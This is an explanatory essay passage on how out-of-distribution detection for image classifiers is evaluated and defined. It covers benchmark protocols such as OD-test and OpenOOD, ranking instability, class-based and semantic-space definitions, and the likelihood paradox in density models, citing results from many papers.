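Many detectors, including ODIN, have settings that someone must choose. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argue that two datasets are not enough for a fair test, and propose OD-test, a procedure that uses three.

Suppose CIFAR-10 is the source dataset. The researchers pick a second dataset, such as MNIST, and choose the detector's settings and threshold so that it separates the two as well as possible. They then measure its accuracy at separating CIFAR-10 from a third dataset that it has not seen, such as TinyImageNet, and do not count its performance on the first pair. They repeat this with other combinations, after removing any classes that the datasets share, and average the results.

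To show what the third dataset adds, Shafaei and colleagues trained an ordinary binary classifier to tell the source dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on that pair, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing scores 50%. Very little of what it had learned applied there, which is also good evidence that networks easily separate datasets by whatever happens to differ between them.

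They ran 308 such experiments for each method. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. A method that compared raw pixels with those of the nearest training image beat the MSP on average, mostly because it did well on simple images such as digits. The MSP and ODIN both worked better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is newer and was the more accurate classifier on average.

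These accuracies are not comparable with the AUROCs of 95% or more in earlier papers. OD-test sets the threshold on one OOD dataset and applies it to another, so a detector can rank images well and still lose accuracy because the threshold is in the wrong place. This makes the test harsher but closer to deployment, where the threshold has to be set before the unfamiliar inputs arrive.

OpenOOD v1.5 uses a milder form of this idea, setting aside OOD images for tuning whose classes do not appear in the test. Under these rules, ODIN did worse on a network trained on CIFAR-10 than MSP, the method it was meant to improve. The networks and OOD sets also differ from those in the ODIN paper, so tuning may not fully explain the result.

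But images from separate classes can still come from the same source. The tuning images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, and the test includes other TinyImageNet classes. For ImageNet, both the tuning images and one of the test sets come from OpenImage-O. A setting that happens to suit the look of TinyImageNet would therefore still raise the score somewhat, which OD-test would prevent.

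The same concern applies to detectors that use OOD images in training. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues trained one of these, outlier exposure, with images from 597 ImageNet classes. TinyImageNet, also a subset of ImageNet, is one of the two OOD sets they consider similar to CIFAR. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure beat the MSP by 8.0 points on the similar sets but by only 3.7 points on digits, textures and scenes. When the in-distribution images also came from ImageNet, so that their source no longer distinguished them from the OOD images used in training, outlier exposure beat the MSP by 1.5 points on similar images and trailed it by 1.1 on the rest. We would expect this pattern if the network had partly learned to recognise ImageNet pictures. The evidence isn't conclusive, because on CIFAR-10 the two gains were closer, at 6.8 and 5.3 points.

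### Rankings that change with the pair and the training run

Whether or not the scores are inflated, which detector scores higher can depend on the dataset pair and the amount of training data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* compares detectors on 16 pairs made from three in-distribution and seven OOD datasets, with no OOD images used for tuning. No detector beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 when the researchers trained the networks on a tenth of the data. They attribute the drop to the Mahalanobis detector's need to estimate how thousands of pairs of features vary together, which takes a lot of data.

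Two toy examples in the same paper show that such reversals can occur without faulty experiments. In both, a straight line separates two classes of points on a plane, and the classifier labels every in-distribution test point correctly. Its confidence increases with a point's distance from the line. In one example, the OOD points are very far from the line and from all the training data. Their MSP is higher than that of any in-distribution point, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training point scores 100%.

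In the other example, the OOD points lie close to the line, where the classifier is least confident, and the MSP scores 100%. A few stray training points lie nearby and the normal points are widely scattered, so the distance detector scores the OOD points as quite normal. Its AUROC falls to 32.5%, worse than guessing. Which detector is better depends on where the OOD points are. The paper concludes that the task as usually posed is too broad, and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently.

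Scores from OpenOOD v1.5 show the same thing on real images. In this selection, KNN scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images in the network's features, while ReAct and ASH alter the network's internal activations before computing a score. In the benchmark, "near" OOD sets are harder to detect and "far" sets are easier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
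|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

These are AUROCs from 2023. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, where the 2016 baseline beats it by more than 12 points.

The ranking can also change when the datasets stay the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights among other things. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.27 points. But with house numbers as the OOD set, KNN's AUROC varied by 50 points between the best and worst seeds. Depending on the seed, KNN was the best or the worst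 of seven detectors.

Other choices that papers often leave out also had large effects. A detector that uses the largest logit had AUROCs from 70% to 89% on three public versions of a ResNet, all with about 93% accuracy. The same detector scored 93% when the researchers augmented the training images by cropping and padding, but 51% when they used MixUp, which blends pairs of images. The MSP's scores varied by 36 points across eight training runs of a text classifier. By comparison, Szyc and colleagues list gaps of 0.1 to 2.5 points between the best and second-best detectors on a standard benchmark. They recommend that researchers report all such details and give confidence intervals over several training runs, though they admit that retraining large models is expensive.

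The 50-point range is probably an extreme case. When Zhang and colleagues tested KNN on CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet and three training runs, the standard deviation of its average score was at most 0.2 points. Szyc and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from fitting a description of each class to about 2,000 features with only 5,000 images per class, and a smaller network has fewer features. In their image tests, detectors that use only the logits were much steadier. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the top three kept the same order for all ten seeds. A random seed can therefore change a ranking, but how often it does depends on the network, the detector and the pair of datasets.

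### Near sets, far sets and a first check

Benchmark builders have mainly responded by cleaning the OOD sets and reporting near-OOD and far-OOD scores separately. OpenOOD (Yang et al., 2022) answers the complaint about easy datasets by noting that recent work concentrates on near-OOD images. It defines near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in semantics, and far-OOD sets as also having an obviously different style. By this rule, it classes pictures of clothing as near-OOD for handwritten digits because the two have similar backgrounds.

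A year later, OpenOOD v1.5 changed the rule for ImageNet and put the datasets on which detectors did badly in the near group, because Zhang and colleagues found it too hard to decide which classes are close to ImageNet's thousand. It put iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the far group, where the 2022 version had not listed them. Near scores on ImageNet are therefore lower partly because of how the datasets were sorted, and contamination in SSB-hard probably lowers them further. The benchmark does sort the datasets for CIFAR by content, but content doesn't reliably predict difficulty. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the MSP scored higher on the near group (80.3%) than on the far group (77.8%).

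Separating near sets from far sets is still useful, because a single average would hide where a method improves. On ImageNet, ASH improved on the MSP by 10.5 points for far sets but only 2.2 points for near sets, so most of the gain was on images that were already easier to detect.

Mukhoti argues that "near" has no definition that is independent of a model, and proposes criteria based on similarity in appearance and in meaning. A good near-OOD set should look like the training data but mean something different. A good "shifted" set should look different but keep the same meaning, and a far set should differ in both respects. Mukhoti measures similarity in appearance by comparing images' activations in a pretrained network, which track human judgements of visual similarity fairly well, and measures difference in meaning by how much several classifiers disagree about an image. Mukhoti then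 trains an image generator to produce near-OOD images that look similar to the training set and cause the classifiers to disagree.

The resulting images are harder to detect than most of the usual ones. A group of five ViTs trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 98.2% on OpenImage-O and 95.1% on ImageNet-O, but 88.1% on the generated images. The group did worse only on Species, at 75.6%, where the 57% contamination alone would limit a detector that identified every class perfectly to about 72%. However, the generated images are jumbled patches of familiar objects, so they don't show any new class, and their difference in meaning was confirmed using other classifiers rather than human judgments.

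Mukhoti's results also partly support the old pairs, because models that did better on the generated images generally did better on the usual datasets too. The study compares different things from *No True State-of-the-Art?*, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Nearly all of Mukhoti's detectors compute their scores from the classifier's output probabilities or logits, and the networks range from ResNets that do little better than guessing to strong ViTs. Large differences between networks may well remain when the OOD set changes, even if small differences between unrelated kinds of detector do not.

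The easiest pairs no longer separate good detectors. Mukhoti cites a ViT that scored about 96% with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and over 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and house numbers as OOD. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that going from 99.2% to 99.4% on such a benchmark was no longer valuable. Researchers have since begun using newer test sets alongside the old ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set for ImageNet.

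Ahmed and Courville think OOD tests should mostly concern new classes, but they allow that dataset pairs might be useful as a very preliminary check. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such a check is worth running. Alongside NINCO, they provide 17 "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images such as plain colours and noise, and count a detector as failing if it accepts more than 10% of a set. Several of the detectors that do best on natural photographs fail badly. With a ConvNext, a modern image network, ViM beat the MSP on NINCO, accepting 41.5% of OOD images on average compared with 47.2%. But ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, the kind a covered or broken camera might produce, while the MSP rejected them all.

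## The view that out-of-distribution means a class outside the task

Ahmed and Courville object to dataset pairs because they think a detector should flag only semantic shift. In their definition, the task determines which changes are semantic. Two collections of images differ in many ways, and most of these, such as the camera or the file compression, are irrelevant to the task, so a good classifier should ignore them. If an object recogniser became less sure of a dog because the dog was standing somewhere unusual, it would be relying on the background, which Ahmed and Courville count as a bias.

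Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The photo is an anomaly for a scene classifier, which has to judge the combination of objects in the room. An object recogniser should still label the bed correctly despite the odd setting. The same photo is therefore OOD for one task and in-distribution for the other, and studying the photo alone can't determine which applies. They extend this point to detectors that estimate how probable an image is without reference to any classifier, where a low probability is meaningless until someone specifies the task.

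They also list uses in which people clearly want to hear about new classes. A website that identifies wildlife should send a photo of an unknown species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool should not file an unfamiliar disease under a known one. These cases are convincing, but the general argument, that nobody needs a warning about a difference a good model would ignore, holds only if the model in use is a good one.

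The survey by Yang and colleagues defines out-of-distribution (OOD) data by the condition P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), meaning that the distribution of labels has changed. Read literally, this would include a change in proportions alone, as when a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs is given nine cats for every dog. A second condition rules out such cases: OOD examples should have no labels in common with the training data. The survey reports that most researchers read "out-of-distribution" this way, and later papers support this. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) describes semantic shift as the main focus of the field, and *COOkeD* (2025) counts every input as in-distribution unless its class is new.

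Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. A medical classifier or a game-playing program should reject anything unfamiliar if it is too unreliable outside its training conditions or the stakes are too high. More broadly, they say a detector should catch inputs to which the model cannot generalise or is not meant to.

The class view is attractive because it hardly needs P. CIFAR-10's ten class names are known, even though the distribution behind the dataset is not. Unlike the literal definition, the class view also gives identical images the same status whichever dataset they came from.

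### Leaving one class out

If out-of-distribution means a new class, the natural test is to leave one class out of training and see whether the network can detect it. Ahmed and Courville trained networks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and scored how well each network picked out the tenth from the full test set. They repeated this for every class, with three training runs each. Because the known and unknown images came from the same dataset, the test avoided most of the incidental differences that make detection easy when the unknown images come from another dataset.

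Ahmed and Courville report an average precision of 34.92% using the MSP as the score, where guessing would give 10%. The results ranged from 14.13% for automobiles to 49.11% for deer. Automobiles probably scored lowest because trucks were still among the training classes, so the network confidently mislabeled automobiles as trucks. ODIN averaged 36.63% with the same settings throughout, since tuning them would have required examples of the missing class.

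The two researchers then also trained the networks to predict how an image had been rotated. They reasoned that this depends on an object's overall shape and not just its texture. Average precision with the MSP rose to 40.22%, and accuracy on the known classes rose from 96.03% to 96.83%. The gain in average precision was very uneven, with cats going from 38% to 53% but ships only from 28% to 29%.

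Higher accuracy did not always improve detection. When Ahmed and Courville covered part of the middle of each training image, accuracy rose to 96.27% while average precision fell to 34.41%. That drop is no larger than the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the extra accuracy did not help detection than to say, as they do, that detection suffered.

CIFAR-10's classes are quite different from one another, but someone monitoring wildlife needs to notice a new kind of spider among other spiders. Ahmed and Courville therefore also built five groups of similar classes from ImageNet and left out one class at a time.

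| Group | Classes | Guessing | MSP | MSP, with rotation task | Accuracy without rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% | 88.2% |

The middle columns show average precisions from 2019. The scores for snakes and spiders are only a little above guessing, and the rotation task barely helps. One spider, *Argiope aurantia*, scored 13%, which is below the guessing rate, so the networks tended to be more confident about this unknown spider than about the spiders they had learned. Scores for fungi were much higher, perhaps because a stinkhorn and a coral fungus look less alike than two snakes do.

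These figures are far below the 95% or 99% that papers report for dataset pairs. Part of the gap comes from the metric, average precision, which depends on how common OOD images are in the test. They make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test but about half of a typical dataset pair. A detector that flags half of the OOD images and a tenth of the others would have a precision of 36% on the CIFAR-10 test and 83% on the dataset pair. Ahmed and Courville chose average precision because they expect anomalies to be rare in practice, and the AUROC would not have shown how many of the flagged images were false alarms.

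The metric can't explain everything, though, since Liang and colleagues' AUROCs were also low when they held out some CIFAR-100 classes. The task itself is harder when both groups come from the same dataset, as the pixel model's failure on held-out classes showed.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also argues that a classifier trained only to separate known classes is the wrong tool for finding unknown ones. Its uncertainty reflects doubt about which known label fits best, but a detector has to determine whether any of them fits. For example, a network trained with a truck class but no car class may label a car as a truck with very little uncertainty.

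Detectors can still use shortcuts in held-out class tests. Ahmed and Courville point out that people usually photograph race cars on a track and ringneck snakes in someone's hand, because the snakes are small. A detector could rely on the hand instead of the snake. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) includes a joke detector that picks out CIFAR-10's airplanes by counting blue pixels, and its AUROC of 68% was about as good as that of other models in the comparison. Ahmed and Courville prefer leaving out each class in turn to using a single fixed split, because one such shortcut is then less likely to decide the result.

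### Whether a cat is new to a dog-and-vehicle classifier

The class view depends on whether each input's class is on the task's list. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives a simple case in which that question may not have a definite answer. A classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles is shown a cat. The training data contained no cats, so the cat seems to belong to a new class. But the same classifier could equally be one that separates animals from vehicles and whose training animals all happened to be dogs. In that case the cat belongs to a familiar class but looks unfamiliar, and "animal" is the correct answer.

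The training images fit both descriptions, just as they fit both rules in the puzzle about red and yellow pixels. The label "dog" doesn't settle which description to use, although it seems to match the first better, because labels are often narrower or wider than what their users care about. A driver-assistance system might only need to detect that something alive is in the road, while a camera that controls a kennel door needs to tell dogs from cats.

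Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky faced this problem across many classes when they built a set of OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Both ImageNet-1K and the larger ImageNet-21K take their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of meaning. The ImageNet-21K classes missing from ImageNet-1K can't all be used as OOD, because some overlap with training classes. "Frozen dessert", for example, is missing from ImageNet-1K but includes ice cream, which is a training class. The researchers therefore removed every category above or below a training class in the hierarchy. To deal with cases like the cat, they also widened each training class, roughly to the broadest category that contained no other training class, before deciding what to exclude.

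Even this left errors, because WordNet does not list "cattle" under "herbivore", so they removed all living things. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand, dropping pairs such as violin and viola that people can't reliably tell apart in photos. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

This is a sensible way to build a clean test, but it leaves out the disputed cases without settling them. It also leaves out all animals, plants and fungi, even though a new species was Ahmed and Courville's leading example of something a detector should catch.

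Another response is to replace the yes-or-no decision with a position in a class hierarchy. *ProHOC* (2025) places an unfamiliar input at the most suitable level, so an unknown breed of cat gets the label "cat". At each branching point, the method assigns probabilities to the branches below and to "none of these". Suppose an image has a 90% probability of being an animal, a 90% probability of being a cat if it is an animal, and a 60% probability of being none of the known breeds if it is a cat. The probability that it is a cat of unknown breed is the product of these, about 49%. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) continues this work.

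If the dog-and-vehicle classifier answered "some other animal," that would be useful to both the driver and the kennel. But someone has to supply the hierarchy, and the trouble with herbivores suggests that even a carefully made one will have gaps.

### Perspective and granularity

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, try to derive the boundary from the training labels. They distinguish two ways "semantic shift" is vague: perspective and granularity. Perspective is the kind of property the labels describe, such as the object in a picture or the picture's style. It affects whether a sketch of a dog counts as a semantic shift. Granularity is how finely the labels divide that property, for instance into dogs and cats or into breeds, which affects whether a new breed counts.

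Their mathematical definition is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. Let μ₁ to μ_k be the average inputs, or centres, of the k training classes. The semantic difference space is everything that can be reached by adding up multiples of the differences between centres:

S = span({μ₁ − μ₂, ..., μ_{k−1} − μ_k}).

All directions at right angles to S form the covariate space. A property with the same average in every class cannot help a linear classifier tell the classes apart, so training drives its weight towards zero. So, under the paper's assumptions, two groups of inputs whose centres differ only in the covariate space produce the same distribution of outputs, however far apart the centres are.

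In an experiment with artificial data, Long and colleagues centred four classes on the points (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Only the first two coordinates differ between classes, so S consists of those two directions. One OOD group was centred on (2, 2, −2, −2), more than five standard deviations from the first class, yet the MSP could not separate it from that class (AUROC 50.5%). Another was centred on (0, 2, 2, 2), only two standard deviations away but in a direction that mattered for the labels, and its AUROC was 78.4%.

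This helps with the cat example. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions, so for a linear classifier of dogs and vehicles, S is just the line through the average dog and the average vehicle. If a cat falls near the dogs on that line, or beyond them, no detector that uses only the classifier's output will flag it.

Real networks are nonlinear, so Long and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet's dog breeds. They trained one network with 100 breeds merged into a single "dog" class, alongside 99 other kinds of object, and another with the same 100 breeds as separate classes. The table gives the MSP's AUROC for both.

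| Training labels | 26 unseen dog breeds | 20 unseen kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| One "dog" class and 99 other objects | 51.4% | 81.1% |
| 100 separate breeds | 74.0% | 95.2% |

All fifteen detectors in the study scored between 50% and 53% on unseen breeds when the labels were merged, and most scored above 70% when the labels were separate. This comparison is fair because the in-distribution test images showed the same 100 breeds both times. The comparison in the right-hand column is less fair, because telling a teapot from dogs is easier than telling it from dogs and 99 other objects.

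They found the same effect for perspective. Using pictures of 300 kinds of object in five styles, they trained one network to name the object and another to name the style. On unseen kinds of object, the MSP's AUROC was 75.1% for the object network and 51.4% for the style network. The theory fits the results for unseen styles less well. The object network should have ignored style, but it detected crude line drawings, a style it had not seen, with an AUROC of 80.4%.

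Long and colleagues advise benchmark builders to choose OOD images that differ within the semantic difference space. By that standard, an unseen dog breed is a fair test for an ImageNet classifier, which learns many breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier. It also gives a principled way to decide the case of the lynx and the house cat, which the class names alone don't provide. The experiment with breeds is the clearest evidence I know of that the training images do not determine what is out of distribution for a classifier.

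However, the advice comes close to defining OOD as whatever the classifier can detect. For example, a mushroom app with two labels, edible and poisonous, might place a species absent from its training data well on the edible side of the one direction it has learned. By this criterion the species would make a poor test case, even though a user would still want a warning about it.

The mathematical results also depend on strong assumptions. The linear result assumes that each class is a round cluster of the same size. The extension to other networks assumes, among other things, that the input variables are statistically independent. Long and colleagues describe this extension as conceptual rather than a full account of how deep networks train.

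They also propose a check on existing benchmarks. They freeze a trained network, then train a linear probe on its internal features, using half of an OOD dataset and an equal number of in-distribution images. If the probe separates the two well but existing detectors do not, they infer that better detectors are possible. On SSB-hard, the probe scored 96.8% and the best detector scored 77.2%, so they recommend the dataset for further research.

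I doubt that inference. Because of the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in SSB-hard, even a detector that judged class perfectly would reach an AUROC of only roughly 79%, and the best detector is already near that. A probe that scores 97% must be using something else, perhaps the look of the particular classes in SSB-hard, which the probe saw in training and a detector would not have seen.

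### Sorting classes by similarity

*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same difficulty in a practical setting. The researchers, at the Politecnico di Torino, wanted to tag social media photos with an existing scene classifier trained on 365 kinds of place. The usual test would count every ImageNet object as OOD for this classifier, apart from a few classes with matching names. But a photo labelled "bed" in ImageNet often shows a bedroom, so "bedroom" is a good tag for it. The classifier likewise labelled a photo of a mountain tent as a campsite.

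They therefore sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes one by one into in-distribution and out-of-distribution, using two methods. The first measured how close each class is in WordNet to the nearest places, by averaging three formulas based on paths through the hierarchy. Depending on the cut-off, 56, 90 or 140 classes counted as in-distribution. In the second, they went through the classes by hand and accepted any object that people typically associate with one of the places, which gave 356 classes.

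The gap between 140 and 356 is expected because WordNet's hierarchy groups things by kind, placing a bed near other furniture and a bedroom near other rooms. Recalcati and colleagues acknowledge that the usual similarity measures miss relations between a scene and the objects in it, such as the one in their bed example.

The choice of labels affected which detector scored best. With the three WordNet cut-offs, a separate detector trained on the network's internal features had AUROCs of 70% to 71%, while the largest logit had 66% to 69%. With the hand-made labels, the largest logit rose to about 76% and the separate detector fell to about 68%. The hand-labelled tests also included images from another collection, so the labels may not account for the whole reversal. Recalcati and colleagues warn that some of their own labels may have favoured the network's biases, particularly with animals.

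Even a perfect list would not fully capture Ahmed and Courville's view, because a rule for whole classes has to give "bed" the same status in a bedroom as in a kitchen.

### The heap of sand and graded shift

The problem with these lists may be that there is no boundary to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by the same four researchers as the work on dog breeds, for this reason compares the problem to the paradox of the heap of sand. A long chain of slight changes can lead from an African elephant, through an African bush elephant and other large animals, to something nobody would call an elephant.

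Some cases are still clear, since a single grain is not a heap and a gasket is not an elephant. But the argument does show that a test with many marginal images will partly measure where its makers drew the line. The paper therefore uses a scale instead of a dividing line. Its benchmark, IS-OOD, measures how far each of about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images is from ImageNet-1K.

The measurements use CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching description get similar ones. The researchers wanted to separate what a picture shows from how it looks, and they started with text because it is easy to edit. In a phrase such as "a sketch of a dog", one can change only the subject ("a sketch of a car") or only the style ("a blurry photo of a dog"). They used many such phrases to learn a rearrangement of CLIP's numbers in which the first half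 responds mainly to the subject and the second half mainly to the style. They then applied the same rearrangement to images.

An image's semantic shift is the distance between its first half and that of its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. Using the tenth-nearest reduces the influence of stray images. Covariate shift is measured in the same way, using the second half. Dividing each scale into eight levels gives 64 groups of images, though some contain too few to use.

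The separation worked fairly well. With the semantic half alone, CLIP still identified the correct ImageNet class 67% of the time, compared with 70% with all the numbers. With the style half, it was correct 7% of the time, which is low but well above the 0.1% expected by chance.

The researchers then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. For most of them, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, and it changed much less with covariate shift. KNN gained the most, at 6.6 points per level, and the MSP gained 5.6. This supports the class view because it suggests that most detectors respond to what an image shows. It also means that a single score for "new classes" depends heavily on how many of them are only slightly new.

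GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, gained only 1.3 points per level, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from the network's features, gained only 0.8. The researchers suggest that these two detectors may rely on low-level features that CLIP does not capture. But on their additional set of artificial images, GradNorm gained 2.9 points per level, more than the MSP's 2.3. GradNorm's weak response to differences in meaning may therefore be due more to the images than to the method.

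The paper calls CLIP a "referee" that can fairly judge the degree of each shift, and gives two reasons. CLIP was trained on a very large amount of data, which the researchers assume included everything in the benchmark, and an automatic measure involves less personal judgement than sorting images by hand. The second reason is reasonable, but using CLIP is still a choice about which differences matter. The researchers chose the phrases used to train the system to treat object names as meaning and words like "sketch" as style. A classifier of artistic styles would need the opposite. The paper also concedes that CLIP does not treat text and images in exactly the same way, so a division learned from phrases may not carry over exactly to pictures.

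The same researchers' experiment with dogs gives a further reason to doubt that one model can judge what is out-of-distribution for every classifier. The distance CLIP assigns between a photo of an unfamiliar breed and a set of training photos doesn't depend on how the training photos are labelled. But the detectors could find the unfamiliar breeds only when the labels distinguished breeds, not when all the dogs were simply labelled "dog".

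## The view that out-of-distribution means improbable under the training distribution

The class view needs a list of classes, which some datasets lack. A factory might have thousands of photos of undamaged machine parts and no other labels. The obvious alternative is to call an input OOD when it is improbable under the training distribution P, whatever it shows. This definition needs neither labels nor a task, so an unfamiliar breed of dog is judged the same way whether the training images are labeled by breed or just as "dog".

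The usual method goes back to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. A researcher fits a model of P to the training inputs, computes the density p(x) of each new input x, and flags the input if p(x) is below a threshold. The density, which researchers often call the likelihood, is the probability that a draw lands in a tiny region around x, divided by the region's volume. The reasoning is that a classifier was trained on few examples where p(x) is low, so its predictions there shouldn't be trusted. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes this kind of scoring as a central paradigm for generative models.

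This view depends on P much more than the class view does. Ten class names are no longer enough, because the detector needs the density p at every possible input, and many different densities fit the training images. But the main criticisms of this view would apply even if we knew P exactly.

### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10. They then compared the densities of CIFAR-10's test images and photos of house numbers in bits per dimension. This is roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value using the model, so a lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference averages about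 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density of the house numbers about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher.

A model trained on clothing images also gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest densities to images of a single plain colour. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) report an AUROC below 10% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, far worse than guessing.

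Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that nothing paradoxical is going on, and give an example with a single number as the input. Let P be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q have the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1. The log density under P is

log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2 ≈ −0.919 − x²/2.

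The average of x² is 1 for draws from P and 0.01 for draws from Q. The average log density under P is therefore about −1.42 for draws from P and −0.92 for draws from Q, which cluster near zero, where p is highest. A detector that flags low densities would have an AUROC of about 6%, even though it uses the exact density p rather than a learned estimate.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the high densities of the house numbers similarly. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" it. When the researchers made images greyer, which pulls pixel values towards the middle, the model assigned them higher densities.

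Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a test for outliers, meaning values unusual for P. A draw of 0.05 isn't an outlier of P by any ordinary standard, even if it came from Q, so detecting it is a different task from detecting outliers.

An identity that Kim and Yoon take from earlier work shows when the ranking reverses. With a perfect model of P, the average log density of P's draws minus that of Q's draws is

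KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. KL(Q‖P) measures how poorly P predicts draws from Q and is never negative. In the example, KL(Q‖P) is 1.81 and the entropy difference is −2.30, for a total of about −0.50. Even if Q is very different from P, draws from Q can have a higher average log-density under P than draws from P do, if Q is concentrated enough.

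Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding faint random noise to the images of house numbers, and the AUROC quickly rose to nearly 100%. They then built a detector that adds more noise to an image the less its features resemble those of the training images. It worked about as well when they gave the density model only the noise, so the density model was contributing very little information about what the images showed. A separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, measured the similarity.

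### The same inputs in different coordinates

Density also depends on how we measure the input. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Then x² is uniformly distributed, because the chance that x² is below t is the chance that x is below √t, which is t. The table shows the density at the same two inputs when x is squared or cubed.

| Quantity recorded | Density where x = 0.1 | Density where x = 0.9 |
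|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

Given the same inputs from the same source, a detector that uses x would flag the small values first, one that uses x² would have no basis for flagging anything, and one that uses x³ would flag the large values first.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a change of coordinates can alter densities almost without limit. If P has a positive density everywhere on a convex space, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes every point's density equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Ordinary image files already reflect such changes, since cameras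 and editing software adjust brightness and colour before anyone fits a model.

One could reply that a stored image can take only finitely many values, so it has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling can't change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh agree that their construction doesn't carry over directly to this case. But someone still has to decide which inputs count as distinct, for example by choosing how finely to record each colour, and that choice changes the probabilities.

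### Outside the support

The support of P is, roughly, the set of inputs that P can produce. Defining OOD inputs as those outside the support avoids the problem with coordinates, because an impossible value of x is still impossible after squaring.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, favour this reading. They would not expect the true CIFAR-10 distribution to produce an image of a house number even in infinitely many draws, though they concede that this assumption can't be tested. If they are right, the true density of such an image is zero, and the density Glow assigns it is wrong.

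They show how a good model could make this mistake. Suppose P gives equal probability to a million images, and Q covers 10,000 others. Suppose also that a model matches P except that 1% of the probability is spread evenly over Q's images. Each of Q's images then has a probability of one in a million, and each of P's has 0.99 in a million, so all of Q's images rank above all of P's. The model still generates one of P's images 99% of the time, and the average log probability of those images is only 0.01 lower than under P.

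The same researchers trained another generative model to give low densities to a set of OOD images, and its score on in-distribution images did not get worse. This supports their view that the problem lies in the models. We can also infer very little about the true density of a house-number image from a model's good score on in-distribution images.

Invisible changes to the data can completely alter the support. Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 would put every possible image in the support, so nothing would be OOD. Human error raises a similar problem. If there is a tiny chance that a labeller lets a house number through by mistake, the collection procedure can produce one, so house numbers are in the support.

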